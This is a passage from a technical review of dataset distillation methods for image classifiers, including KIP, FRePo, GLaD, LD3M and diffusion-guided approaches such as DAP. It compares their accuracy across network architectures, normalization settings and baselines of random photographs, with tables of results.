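The 62.7% is closer to a best case than to what someone would get by training a standard ConvNet on the images. The finite networks had 1,024 filters per layer instead of the usual 128, a fourth convolutional layer that the researchers added by accident, and no instance normalization, which the researchers had removed to take the infinite-width limit. For each dataset, the researchers also tried images from up to 12 stages of distillation, four learning rates and five strengths of weight penalty, then chose the best combination using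 5,000 real validation images. That is 50 times as many images as the distilled set contains at 10 per class.

### Where the accuracy is lost

When trained on all of CIFAR-10 with the same preprocessing, the finite network reached between 82.1% and 84.4% accuracy, depending on the loss function, and the kernel reached 83.2%. The finite network is therefore not simply a weaker learner, and its loss of accuracy on KIP images must come from how the images fit the two learners or from the small size of the dataset.

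Network width is one cause of the accuracy gap between the kernel and the finite network. With 500 distilled images, the gap narrowed as Nguyen, Novak and colleagues increased the number of filters from 8 to 1,024. A network with only 64 filters per layer still exceeded the 60.6% accuracy of augmented gradient matching, so the images don't require an extremely wide network.

A related cause is that KIP optimizes the images for a fixed kernel, while a finite network's features, and therefore its kernel, change during training. The results with learned labels suggest that the images and labels can overfit to the fixed kernel. At 10 images per class, learning the labels raised accuracy by 8 points under the kernel but lowered it by almost 4 points in the finite network. Longer distillation with learned labels also made the data less useful to finite networks. Nguyen, Chen and Lee had seen similar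 overfitting earlier, and reduced it by using smaller batches of real images and stopping sooner.

The scale of the labels may matter for the same reason. Doubling every synthetic label doubles the kernel's predictions and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. A finite network has to move its weights further to reach larger targets, which changes its features more, so smaller labels should keep it closer to the kernel. Learned labels can also take any value, so they don't work directly with the usual classification loss. To use that loss, Nguyen, Novak and colleagues kept only the class with the largest value in each label, which discards most of the learned information.

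Synthetic pixels don't account for all of the loss in accuracy. Label Solve, a variant that uses ordinary photographs and optimizes only the labels, scored 53.6% under the kernel and 49.3% in the network at 10 images per class. This drop of 4.3 points is close to the drop for KIP with fixed labels.

The learning rate matters because the formula assumes tiny steps and unlimited training, whereas a real network takes larger steps and eventually stops. The rate equation above implies that gradient descent corrects errors quickly along combinations of training images with large kernel eigenvalues and slowly along those with small ones. With photographs, most of the kernel's accuracy comes from the top fifth of the eigenvalues. With KIP images made using the convolutional kernel, much more comes from the small eigenvalues. Kernel regression fits the combinations with small eigenvalues almost completely,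 but a finite training run may not, particularly with a penalty on large weights.

All the results in the table use ZCA whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels and has a large effect on accuracy. Without it, accuracy at 10 images per class with fixed labels was 61.0% under the kernel and 49.2% in the network, a drop of 12 points instead of 5. Augmenting the real images during distillation mattered much less, changing the network's accuracy by only 0.1 points at this size. At 50 images per class with learned labels, augmentation raised the kernel's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered the network's by 1.2, so a better score under the kernel doesn't guarantee a better dataset for finite networks. Adding normalization layers to the finite network lowered its accuracy when it trained on squared error, the loss in the KIP formula, but raised it somewhat with the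 classification loss.

### Transfer to other architectures

Nguyen, Chen and Lee expected images made with neural kernels to work for a broad class of networks. *Differentially Private Kernel Inducing Points using features from ScatterNets* (2023), which adapts KIP for privacy, notes that experiments support this expectation but that it has not been proved mathematically.

The experimental support is mixed. Nguyen, Chen and Lee distilled CIFAR-10 into 100 images using a mixture of kernels for shallow fully connected and convolutional networks. Two finite networks of those types reached 43.1% and 43.7% accuracy when trained on the images, but a WideResNet, whose kernel was not in the mixture, reached only 33.3%. When all three networks were trained on 100 random photographs instead, the WideResNet did best, with 27.9% against 24.5% and 26.2%. A general difficulty with small datasets therefore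 can't explain its 10-point deficit on the distilled images.

They also made images in which 90% of the pixels were random noise that the optimizer couldn't change. The fully connected and convolutional networks still did 11 to 13 points better on these images than on clean photographs, while the WideResNet did 4 points worse. A small number of optimized pixels can carry a lot of information for the network types used in distillation, but much less of it is useful to a different type.

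Cross-architecture scores for the convolutional version of KIP differ sharply between papers. The table compares results from Li and colleagues' 2025 paper on hyperbolic distillation with those from Zhou and colleagues, both for CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class.

| Evaluation network | Li and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 47.6 | 62.7 |
| VGG | 42.1 | 30.1 (BN) |
| ResNet | 36.8 | 45.8 (BN) |
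| AlexNet | 24.4 | 57.2 |

AlexNet scores lowest of all the networks in one column and highest of the unfamiliar networks in the other. The 62.7% is the original paper's score under its favorable conditions; Zhou and colleagues got 58.2% when they tested a ConvNet without normalization. Li and colleagues don't describe how the networks in their KIP row were trained. Their figures may come from an earlier paper, since Cazenavette and colleagues had also reported much lower KIP scores than Zhou and colleagues did.

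Preprocessing could account for some of the disagreement, since the 47.6% for the ConvNet is close to the 49.2% that Nguyen, Novak and colleagues got without whitening. Normalization could also contribute. In Zhou and colleagues' results, KIP images transfer best to AlexNet, which, like the kernel that made them, has no normalization layers, and worst to a VGG with batch normalization. That pattern makes sense for KIP, but it doesn't explain AlexNet's 24.4% in the other column. Until someone reruns the experiments and varies these settings one at a time, KIP's cross-architecture gap on CIFAR-10 could be from about 5 points to more than 30, depending on the network and the source.

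### Kernels from random and trained networks

Because the exact kernel requires so much computation, researchers replaced it with features from finite networks. *Data Distillation* (2023), a survey, describes RFAD, a 2022 method that computes similarities from the features of randomly initialized networks. Its kernel approximates the neural network Gaussian process kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network when only the last layer trains. This takes much less computation than the tangent kernel, which includes the gradients of every layer. RFAD also replaces the squared error on real images with a classification loss. According to the survey, RFAD was faster and more accurate than KIP.

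Random features don't include anything that a network learns during training. Zhou and colleagues' method, which they call FRePo, deals with this by taking its features from the pool of partly trained networks described earlier. If $\phi_\theta(X)$ is the matrix of last-layer features that a network with weights $\theta$ computes from the images $X$, the two kernel matrices are

$$K^{\theta}_{ts} = \phi_\theta(X_t)\,\phi_\theta(X_s)^{\top}, \qquad K^{\theta}_{ss} = \phi_\theta(X_s)\,\phi_\theta(X_s)^{\top}.$$

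These go directly into the KIP loss and change as the networks in the pool train. The method assumes that data useful for the last layer also help train the rest of the network.

The results suggest this assumption is reasonable. On CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class, Zhou and colleagues got 68.0% accuracy from regression on trained features and 65.5% from an ordinary network. That 2.5-point drop is much smaller than KIP's drop of almost 17 points with learned labels, even though FRePo also learns its labels. The comparison isn't exact, because FRePo's regression uses features from a network already trained on the distilled images.

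FRePo is also much faster than trajectory matching. With one image per class on CIFAR-100, it reached 23.4% accuracy in 38 seconds, whereas trajectory matching took 3,805 seconds to reach 24.0%. It was fast enough to distill ImageNet-1K at 64 by 64 pixels, where one distilled image per class gave 7.5% accuracy, compared with 1.1% for random photographs. FRePo still depends on network width. Accuracy fell significantly when the network had too few features for the regression, so Zhou and colleagues used a wider ConvNet than usual.

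### FRePo on other architectures

Zhou and colleagues distilled their images with a ConvNet-BN and tested them on several other networks. Zhao and colleagues (2023) later tested the method themselves. Both sets of results are for CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class.

| Evaluation network | Zhou and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet-BN | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ConvNet without normalization | 65.5 | – |
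| AlexNet | 61.9 | – |
| VGG-BN | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-BN | 57.7 | 53.0 |
| VGG-IN | – | 35.0 |

In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, no network trained on FRePo's images scores more than 8 points below the ConvNet. With trajectory-matching images, in the same tests, just removing the ConvNet's normalization lowers accuracy by 23 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that instance normalization hurts transfer when the distillation network uses it, and that FRePo's more natural-looking images contain less that is specific to one architecture.

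Zhao and colleagues' scores for two VGG networks that differ only in the normalization layer show that results still depend strongly on normalization, even though removing it from the ConvNet has no effect. FRePo images work well in networks without normalization or with the type used in distillation, but at least one network with instance normalization learns poorly from them. Using a pool of networks with different starting weights and stages of training doesn't address this, because they all have the same architecture.

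## Optimizing images inside a generator

KIP and FRePo change the network used in distillation but let every pixel take any value. In 2023, Cazenavette and colleagues proposed Generative Latent Distillation (GLaD), which restricts the images instead. It keeps an existing matching objective but optimizes the internal codes of an image generator rather than pixels. They argue that free pixels pick up high-frequency patterns that suit only the distillation network, and that a generator makes such patterns harder to produce.

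### How GLaD works

A generator $G$ is a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image $G(z)$. GLaD stores one code per synthetic image, so the distilled dataset is

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\,G(z) : z \in \mathcal{Z}\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of codes. The generator's weights stay fixed. Each step generates the images from the current codes, computes the usual matching loss $\mathcal{L}$ with a ConvNet, and adjusts the codes to lower it. By the chain rule,

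$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathcal{Z}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathcal{S}} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{S}}{\partial \mathcal{Z}}.$$

The first factor is the gradient that ordinary distillation uses to update pixels. The second factor converts that gradient into a change to the codes. If lowering the loss requires a pixel pattern that no small change to the codes can produce, that part of the gradient has no effect. After distillation, the evaluation network trains on the finished images as usual, without the generator.

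A large generator needs a lot of memory, so GLaD computes the two factors separately. It generates the images once without keeping the intermediate values, finds $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\mathcal{S}$, clears the memory, and then generates the images again to find $\partial\mathcal{S}/\partial\mathcal{Z}$. This saves nearly 2 GB per image at 128 by 128 pixels, but doubles the time spent in the generator.

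### Choosing a layer

GLaD uses StyleGAN-XL, a GAN with two parts. The first turns random noise and a class label into a "style code". The second starts from a fixed input and builds the image in a series of blocks, each adjusted by the style code. The simplest option, optimizing a separate style code for each block, keeps the images realistic, but Cazenavette and colleagues found it too restrictive for distillation.

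The optimization instead starts partway through the second network. It adjusts the features that enter block $n$ and the style codes for that block and all later ones, and ignores everything before block $n$. With an early starting block, most of the generator still shapes the image, so the result looks fairly natural, while a late one gives the optimizer almost as much freedom as it has with pixels.

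Intermediate blocks gave the best accuracy on new architectures, with block 12 best for trajectory matching, block 16 for gradient matching and block 20 for distribution matching. *Hierarchical Features Matter* (2024) argues that the best layer also varies between datasets, so using one layer for all of them takes many preliminary experiments and still won't suit every dataset. It also points out that starting partway through discards the guidance of the early layers, which carry information about an image's main subject. Its method instead searches through several layers.

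### Results on new architectures

Cazenavette and colleagues tested GLaD on ten subsets of ImageNet, each with ten classes. ImageNet-A contains the classes that a trained ResNet50 recognizes best, ImageNet-B the next ten, and so on to ImageNet-E. The other five are ImageNette, ImageWoof (dog breeds), birds, fruits and cats. The researchers used a five-block ConvNet to distill one image per class at 128 by 128 pixels. They then trained an AlexNet, a VGG11, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on the distilled images and averaged the four accuracies. The pixel and GLaD versions used the same settings. The table gives accuracies in percent for ImageNet-A.

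| Matching objective | ConvNet, pixels | ConvNet, GLaD | New networks, pixels | New networks, GLaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching | 51.7 | 50.7 | 33.4 | 39.9 |
| Gradient matching | 43.2 | 44.1 | 38.7 | 41.8 |
| Distribution matching | 39.4 | 41.0 | 27.2 | 31.6 |

GLaD improved the four-network average for all three objectives on all ten subsets. It reduced the cross-architecture gap, averaged over the subsets, from 13.2 to 8.2 points for trajectory matching, from 10.3 to 8.8 for distribution matching, and from 5.4 to 4.3 for gradient matching.

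With trajectory matching, the new networks gained an average of 3.6 points and the ConvNet lost an average of 1.4, as would be expected if the generator removed features specific to the ConvNet. With the other two objectives, the ConvNet also improved, by about half as much as the new networks, which suggests that much of the benefit there comes from better images in general.

Part of the remaining gap exists even without distillation. When trained on all the real images of ImageNet-A, the ConvNet reached 90.6% accuracy and the new networks reached between 77.5% and 81.0%, perhaps because the researchers didn't tune the training settings for each network. With the trajectory-matching images made with GLaD, the ConvNet reached about 56% of its full-data accuracy and the new networks about 51%. With the pixel versions, the figures were 57% and 42%.

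The results may be biased because the researchers chose the layer by measuring accuracy on new architectures, using some of the same subsets that appear in the results. For trajectory matching, they used ImageNet-A to E. GLaD's average gain was 4.4 points on those five subsets and 2.8 on the others. But the others are harder, and the gains were similar as a share of accuracy above chance (22% on the five and 26% on the others), so the choice of layer probably didn't inflate the result by much.

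The benefit is less consistent with more images per class or with smaller images. At ten images per class on ImageNet-A, GLaD raised accuracy from 52.3% to 53.1% for gradient matching and from 52.6% to 52.8% for distribution matching. On CIFAR-10 at one image per class, average accuracy over the four new networks rose from 24.1% to 28.0% for trajectory matching, from 22.6% to 23.8% for distribution matching and from 26.0% to 26.3% for gradient matching. Even with trajectory matching, the vision transformer gained only 1.5 points, while the ResNet18 gained almost 7.

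### Untrained generators

GLaD's images look more natural than images optimized as pixels, and they also transfer better. Cazenavette and colleagues tested whether the realism explains the better transfer by changing the generator. They compared the StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet with one trained on human faces, one trained on Pokémon characters, and one with untrained, random weights. The table gives average accuracy on the four new networks for gradient matching at 256 by 256 pixels, with one image per class.

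| Images optimized as | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-B | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-D | ImageNet-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 38.3 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| Codes, ImageNet generator | 37.4 | 41.5 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 29.3 |
| Codes, untrained generator | 39.3 | 40.3 | 35.0 | 27.9 | 29.8 |
| Codes, Pokémon generator | 39.1 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Codes, faces generator | 38.3 | 40.2 | 34.9 | 27.2 | 29.4 |

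On ImageNet-B, the untrained generator added 7.5 points, compared with 8.7 for the ImageNet generator. All four generators averaged between 34.0% and 34.5% over the five subsets, compared with 29.5% for optimizing pixels directly. The improvement therefore can't come mainly from what a generator has learned about how real objects look.

The four generators share an architecture, StyleGAN-XL, which builds images from coarse grids of features that it repeatedly enlarges and filters. Neighboring pixels depend on many of the same features, even when the weights are random, so the optimizer can't easily set each pixel separately. This favors smooth, spatially connected patterns over pixel-level noise, whatever the picture shows. The distilled images also kept textures specific to their generator, but those differences barely affected accuracy.

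The results from different layers are also evidence against realism as the cause of better transfer. The earliest layers gave the most realistic images, but these transferred less well than images from block 12. In the original gradient-matching experiments, realistic GAN images were also hardly better than random photographs.

Smoothness may help by keeping the images from fitting the ConvNet too closely, or simply by making large images easier to optimize, since changing one number in a code changes many pixels at once. The second effect probably accounts for some of the gain. Going from 128 to 256 pixels across lowered the accuracy of pixel-based images on ImageNet-B from 38.7% to 32.8%, but GLaD's accuracy hardly changed (42.1% and 41.5%). ImageNet-C and E show the same pattern. The ConvNet's own accuracy at the higher resolution would help separate the two effects, but this comparison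 includes only the new networks. Smoothing the images without a generator would be another useful test, for example by optimizing an image pyramid, which builds a picture from coarse and fine layers.

ImageNet-A is an exception. At 256 by 256 resolution, the ImageNet generator scored slightly lower than direct pixel optimization, and the best of the four generators beat direct pixel optimization by only one point. The standard deviations were 5.5 points for the ImageNet generator and 4.7 for direct pixel optimization, so random variation could easily have hidden a gain of about 3 points, the size seen at 128 by 128.

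### Optimizing a diffusion model's codes

*Latent Dataset Distillation with Diffusion Models* (Moser, Raue and colleagues, 2024) replaced the GAN with a latent diffusion model, whose denoiser works on an autoencoder's compressed code for each image instead of on pixels. A second code, the conditioning code, specifies the class to produce. The method, LD3M, optimizes both codes and leaves the model's weights fixed.

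It starts by encoding a random photograph of the class and adding noise to get $z_T$. The denoiser then works backward from step $T$ to step 1, and the decoder turns the final code into an image. The matching gradient has to pass back through all these steps to reach $z_T$ and shrinks along the way. LD3M therefore mixes $z_T$ into every step:

$$z_{t-1} = \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,\mu_\theta(c, z_t) + \frac{t}{T}\, z_T + \text{noise}.$$

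Here $\mu_\theta(c, z_t)$ is the denoiser's estimate of the next code, given the conditioning code $c$. The share of $z_T$ falls steadily as $t$ decreases, so the denoiser has most of the influence near the end. This shortcut made the gradient for the latent code about 67% larger.

The next table averages the published accuracies on new architectures over all ten subsets, at one image per class and 128 by 128 pixels.

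| Matching objective | Pixels | GLaD | LD3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching | 25.4 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| Gradient matching | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.9 |
| Distribution matching | 19.2 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

LD3M improves on GLaD's average accuracy by about 1 point for trajectory and gradient matching and 3.5 points for distribution matching, but the gains can differ widely between networks. In a shorter trajectory-matching run on ImageNette, LD3M beat GLaD by 1.5 points on average. The vision transformer's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 25.1%, while the other three networks stayed within about half a point of their GLaD scores. On CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, the transformer again gained the most, from 23.4% to 29.0%, while the ResNet18 lost a point. LD3M's advantage may therefore come mostly from producing images that suit transformers better, though two comparisons are not enough to be sure.

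The same ImageNette experiment gives more evidence against making distilled images realistic. When Moser and colleagues optimized only the conditioning code, most of the images resembled real photographs, and accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. Optimizing the latent code as well raised accuracy to 22.3%, and adding the shortcut raised it to 28.1%. The final images are more abstract and have higher contrast than GLaD's. Higher accuracy evidently requires giving the optimizer enough freedom to move away from natural images.

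Changing the diffusion model's training data made as little difference as it had with the GAN. At 256 by 256 pixels, average accuracy over ImageNet-A to E was 36.3% with a model trained on either ImageNet or faces, and 36.5% with random weights. This is slightly weaker evidence than the GAN result, because Moser and colleagues don't say whether the decoder also had random weights, and a trained decoder would still favor patterns found in photographs. On ImageNet-A, LD3M reached about 42% with all three models, roughly 4 points more than optimizing pixels directly, but accuracy varied by more than that between the pixel runs.

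With trajectory matching, accuracy improved up to about 40 denoising steps and then fell sharply, and some images collapsed into meaningless patterns. Moser and colleagues suspect that the gradient shrinks too much in long chains despite the shortcut. With 20 steps, distillation took 574 minutes, compared with 693 for GLaD.

For distribution matching, the choice of real images to distill can matter almost as much as the choice of generator. In *Distill the Best, Ignore the Rest*, Moser, Raue and colleagues (2024) ranked the real images by a trained ResNet18's loss on them and removed the hardest before distillation. When they kept only the easiest 20%, GLaD's accuracy with distribution matching rose from 31.6% to 36.8% on ImageNet-A and from 22.4% to 25.1% on average over all ten subsets. That average is close to the 25.9% that LD3M reached with all the real images. For trajectory and gradient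 matching, they kept 60% and the gains were smaller. Easier examples might help the ConvNet just as much, so higher accuracy on new networks doesn't by itself mean a smaller gap between them and the ConvNet.

### Matching codes instead of images

GLaD and LD3M decode their codes into images at every step, because the distillation network takes images as input. *Dataset Distillation in Latent Space* (Duan, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) avoids this by running the matching objective on the codes. It first encodes all the real photographs with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each code has 1/48 as many numbers as the photograph but keeps a grid layout, so a ConvNet can process it. The method then optimizes a small set of synthetic codes against this ConvNet and decodes them only at the end. For 256-by-256 images, a three-block ConvNet can replace the usual six-block one, which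 also saves time and memory.

The distillation network never receives pixels, so it can't directly favor a particular pixel texture, but the codes could still contain patterns that suit only a ConvNet. Duan and colleagues report that distilling the same number of codes or images gives similar accuracy, so the advantages are mainly speed and storage. They use the saved storage for more examples. Moser and colleagues point out that Duan's tests allow 12 codes for every image that other methods store, which makes the results hard to compare with GLaD's.

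### Using the generator differently

The generator can also be used after distillation. *DIVER* adds noise to the code of each finished image, then has the diffusion model remove it. Too much noise erases what distillation put into the image, while too little gives the diffusion model an input unlike those it was trained on. During the middle part of denoising, when most of the picture's content forms, an extra term pulls the code back toward the original. The procedure takes about 2.5 seconds per image and 4 GB of memory, and doesn't need the real dataset. It therefore uses far fewer resources than GLaD or LD3M, which run the generator throughout distillation.

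In their 2024 work on generative dataset distillation, Li and colleagues change the generator's weights instead of its codes. They train a GAN on the real dataset, then adjust its generator so that its images produce the same outputs and intermediate features as real ones in a network drawn from a pool of ConvNets and ResNets. The finished generator can produce distilled sets of any size without further optimization. Because the method also uses several distillation architectures, its transfer results don't isolate the effect of the generator.

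The most radical change is to remove the distillation network. *D$^4$M* (2024) and *MGD$^3$* (2025) sample whole datasets from diffusion models without a matching objective. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Embedding Optimization for Diffusion-Based Dataset Distillation*, also do without a distillation network but still optimize the codes. Their method, DEO, encodes the real images of a class and computes the mean $\mu_{\mathcal{T}}$ and covariance $C_{\mathcal{T}}$ of their codes. It then minimizes

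$$\lVert \mu_{\mathcal{Z}} - \mu_{\mathcal{T}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert C_{\mathcal{Z}} - C_{\mathcal{T}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}},$$

where $\mu_{\mathcal{Z}}$ and $C_{\mathcal{Z}}$ are the mean and covariance of the synthetic codes and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ penalizes codes that are too similar to each other. A version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the same dataset turns the optimized codes into images.

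On ImageWoof at ten images per class, matching only the means gave a ten-layer ResNet 34.3% accuracy. Adding the covariance raised this to 39.8%, even though ten codes can vary along at most nine directions and so can match only a small part of the variation in the real codes. The full loss gave 40.9%.

DEO also reports results for random photographs with each evaluation network, so readers can separate the quality of the images from the strength of the network. The accuracies below are for ImageWoof with hard labels.

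| Evaluation network | Images per class | Random photographs | DEO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 10 | 24.3 | 36.2 | 11.9 |
| ResNet18 | 10 | 27.7 | 41.5 | 13.8 |
| ConvNet | 50 | 41.3 | 55.6 | 14.3 |
| ResNet18 | 50 | 47.9 | 60.1 | 12.2 |

The improvement over photographs is similar for the two networks, and neither benefits more at both sizes. This is expected, since the images were optimized without a classifier. It doesn't show that the covariance term or the codes improve transfer, because photographs already don't favor either architecture much.

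Removing the distillation network may sacrifice some compression on small images. On CIFAR-10 at ten images per class, Li and colleagues report 41.8% accuracy for DEO with soft labels from a teacher. Trajectory matching, which optimizes pixels directly, does better with only hard labels, reaching about 63% on its own ConvNet and 44.7% on a ResNet18-IN. The comparison is rough because the training settings differ, but a smaller gap between architectures is of limited use if accuracy on the new network is no higher.

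## Sampling distilled images from diffusion models

GLaD and LD3M generate their images but still optimize them with a matching loss on a ConvNet. Most recent diffusion-based methods drop that loss. They draw images from a pre-trained model and steer the sampling toward images that make good training data.

A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to real images in small steps. At noise level $t$, the network estimates the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which is the direction in which the noisy image $x$ becomes more probable. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it gradually by taking small steps along the score. A class label specifies what the image should show, and different starting noise produces a different image. The methods below mostly use DiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, or Stable Diffusion, trained on captioned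 images from the web. Both work on compressed codes, as LD3M does.

Sampling ten images per class from DiT already gives a usable training set, but ten random samples are not guaranteed to cover the class well. Minimax (2024) and VLCP address this by fine-tuning the model, Minimax with a loss that rewards representative and varied samples, and VLCP on images paired with text descriptions. D$^4$M instead clusters the codes of real images and generates an image from each cluster's center. MGD$^3$ also finds clusters, but starts from random noise and guides the sample toward a cluster during sampling. ManifoldGD (2026) guides sampling in a similar way.

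### How Diffusion as Priors guides each step

Su, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors*, take their guidance from the diffusion model's own features. Their method, DAP, counts an image as representative if its features are close to those of real images in its class. Writing $\mathcal{R}$ for "representative", Bayes' theorem splits the score into two terms:

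$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid \mathcal{R}) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(\mathcal{R} \mid x).$$

The model already estimates the first term. For the second, DAP needs a distance between images, which it derives from a kernel $K$:

$$D_K(x,y) = \sqrt{K(x,x) + K(y,y) - 2K(x,y)}.$$

By default, $K$ is the dot product of the two images' features, so $D_K$ is the ordinary distance $\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert$. The features $\phi$ come from an intermediate layer of the denoising network. DAP then sets

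$$p(\mathcal{R} \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_j) \rVert\Big),$$

where the $x_j$ are real images of the class and $\gamma$ is the strength of the guidance. Each sampling step has two parts. The sampler first takes its usual step,

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \big(2 - \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\big)\,x_t + \beta_t\, s(x_t, t) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $s$ is the estimated score, $\beta_t$ is the noise level for that step and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. It then moves the result toward the real images:

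$$x_{t-1} = \tilde{x}_{t-1} - \gamma\, \nabla_{x_t} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \lVert \phi(x_t) - \phi(x_{t,j}) \rVert.$$

Here $x_{t,j}$ is a real image with the same amount of noise added, which makes the two sets of features comparable.

The average distance is smallest at a central point among the real features, so the guidance pulls every image of a class toward that point. Only the random noise and the model's score keep the images different. Su and colleagues found that too large a $\gamma$ reduces diversity and accuracy. On ImageNette, guiding only the first 25 of 50 steps worked best. The kernel mattered less, and a Gaussian kernel gave accuracies within about two points of the default.

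### Where a classifier still enters

Su and colleagues argue that DAP's images capture knowledge about the data rather than about an architecture, because no classifier shapes them. This is mostly right, but DiT's features guide the images, so DiT acts as a distillation network and could conceivably favor other transformers. Su and colleagues also used a ResNet18's accuracy to compare layers, guidance strengths and stopping points, though this influences the images much less than optimizing every pixel against a ResNet18 would.

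Other methods use a classifier directly. IGD (2025) guides sampling by an image's estimated influence on a classifier's training, and CaO$_2$ uses a pre-trained classifier to select samples. Su and colleagues say that IGD's use of a ResNet18 biases its images toward that architecture. At 10 images per class, IGD beats DAP on the ResNet18 by 1.3 points on ImageNette and 0.9 on ImageWoof, but on a six-block ConvNet it trails DAP by 2.9 and 2.6 points, respectively. This difference would be explained if fitting the images to the ResNet18 raised IGD's accuracy on that network by about four points. At 50 and 100 images per class, the pattern disappears, and DAP leads by one or two points on every network.

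The bias is also hard to find on ImageNet-1K. In the next table, a ResNet18 supplied soft labels for all three methods.

| Evaluation network | RDED, 10 IPC | IGD, 10 IPC | DAP, 10 IPC | RDED, 50 IPC | IGD, 50 IPC | DAP, 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 48.3 | 52.6 | 54.9 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 40.4 | 39.2 | 43.1 | 53.3 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0 | 47.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
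| Swin Transformer | 42.3 | 44.1 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

On ResNet18, DAP reaches 49.1% at 10 images per class, 3.5 points more than IGD. Its lead on the four other networks is between 2.0 and 4.2 points, so IGD loses almost no more accuracy than DAP when the architecture changes. DAP's lead is largest on the Swin Transformer at 10 images per class but not at 50, so there is little evidence that DiT's features favor transformers.

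*Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026) also uses a reference model and reports accuracies of 86.0% to 87.7% on ImageNette across different pairs of architectures. This spread is small, but gaps are usually small at 100 images per class. Classifier guidance can evidently bring back some dependence on architecture, though much less than pixel optimization does.

### Ten-class and 100-class subsets

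On small subsets of ImageNet, diffusion images are clearly better training data than random photographs. The table gives Su and colleagues' accuracies on ImageWoof with hard labels and includes distribution matching, which optimizes pixels, for comparison.

| IPC | Evaluation network | Random photographs | Distribution matching | DiT, unguided | DAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ConvNet | 25.2 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 37.6 |
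| 10 | ResNet18 | 30.9 | 30.2 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| 50 | ConvNet | 41.9 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 55.8 |
| 50 | ResNet18 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 57.4 | 63.2 |
| 100 | ConvNet | 52.3 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 62.4 |
| 100 | ResNet18 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 71.6 |

At 10 images per class, DAP gains 12.4 points over photographs on the ConvNet and 13.0 on the ResNet18, so the two networks benefit about equally, as with DEO. Without guidance, DiT's advantage over photographs is 7 to 10 points at 10 images per class but almost nothing at 100. Additional samples from the unguided model evidently add less new information than additional photographs do.

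Pixel optimization does better in another comparison. *DMGD* (2026) presents another guided diffusion method that needs no fine-tuning and reports hard-label results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At 10 images per class, its method and the pixel-optimizing IDC-1 both reach 25.7% accuracy, compared with 19.1% for random photographs. At 20 images per class, the diffusion method reaches 34.0% and IDC-1 reaches 29.9%.

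### ImageNet-1K with hard labels

The advantage over photographs is less certain on the full 1,000 classes. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* reran seven distillation methods and compared them with random photographs and coresets. The next table shows a ResNet18's accuracy with hard labels. FADRM+ optimizes images with pre-trained classifiers, following SRe2L. AUM is a coreset of real photographs, chosen by a score explained below.

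| Training images | 10 IPC | 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 9.3 | 39.2 |
| DiT, unguided | 12.9 | 31.2 |
| Minimax | 14.5 | 32.5 |
| ManifoldGD | 15.6 | 39.3 |
| FADRM+ | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| AUM coreset | 18.9 | 43.5 |

At 10 images per class, all three diffusion methods in the table beat random photographs. At 50, ManifoldGD only matches the photographs, and the other two do much worse. Dey and colleagues found the same reversal in their own runs, where D$^4$M scored 5.7% against 5.1% for photographs at 10 images per class, but 27.3% against 40.9% at 100. The diffusion images still did much better than SRe2L's, which reached 14.9% at 100.

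Soft labels hide most of these differences, as they do for other methods. With many soft labels per image, Dey and colleagues' D$^4$M set scored 58.08% at 50 images per class, and random photographs scored 58.10%.

An improvement over another distillation method can therefore be less impressive than it looks. *Learnability-Guided Diffusion* reports 60.1% at 50 images per class, 7.2 points above unguided DiT and about equal to MGD$^3$'s 60.2%. Using soft labels from one teacher, *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* got almost the same score for MGD$^3$ (60.3%), but 58.5% for DiT and 60.6% for random photographs. DAP's 62.7% would be about two points above those photographs. But Su and colleagues did not include photographs in their ImageNet-1K comparison, so the lead holds only if the two laboratories trained their networks in similar ways.

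### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* uses random photographs as a baseline for two ResNets and two transformers. All four trained on ImageNet-1K with soft labels from a ResNet18. The rows for photographs give accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the difference from that accuracy in percentage points.

| Training images | IPC | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Swin | ViT-B/16 |
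|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 10 | 44.6 | 49.9 | 23.9 | 20.5 |
| ManifoldGD | 10 | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.3 | −0.4 |
| VLCP | 10 | −2.8 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| FADRM+ | 10 | +1.4 | +0.8 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
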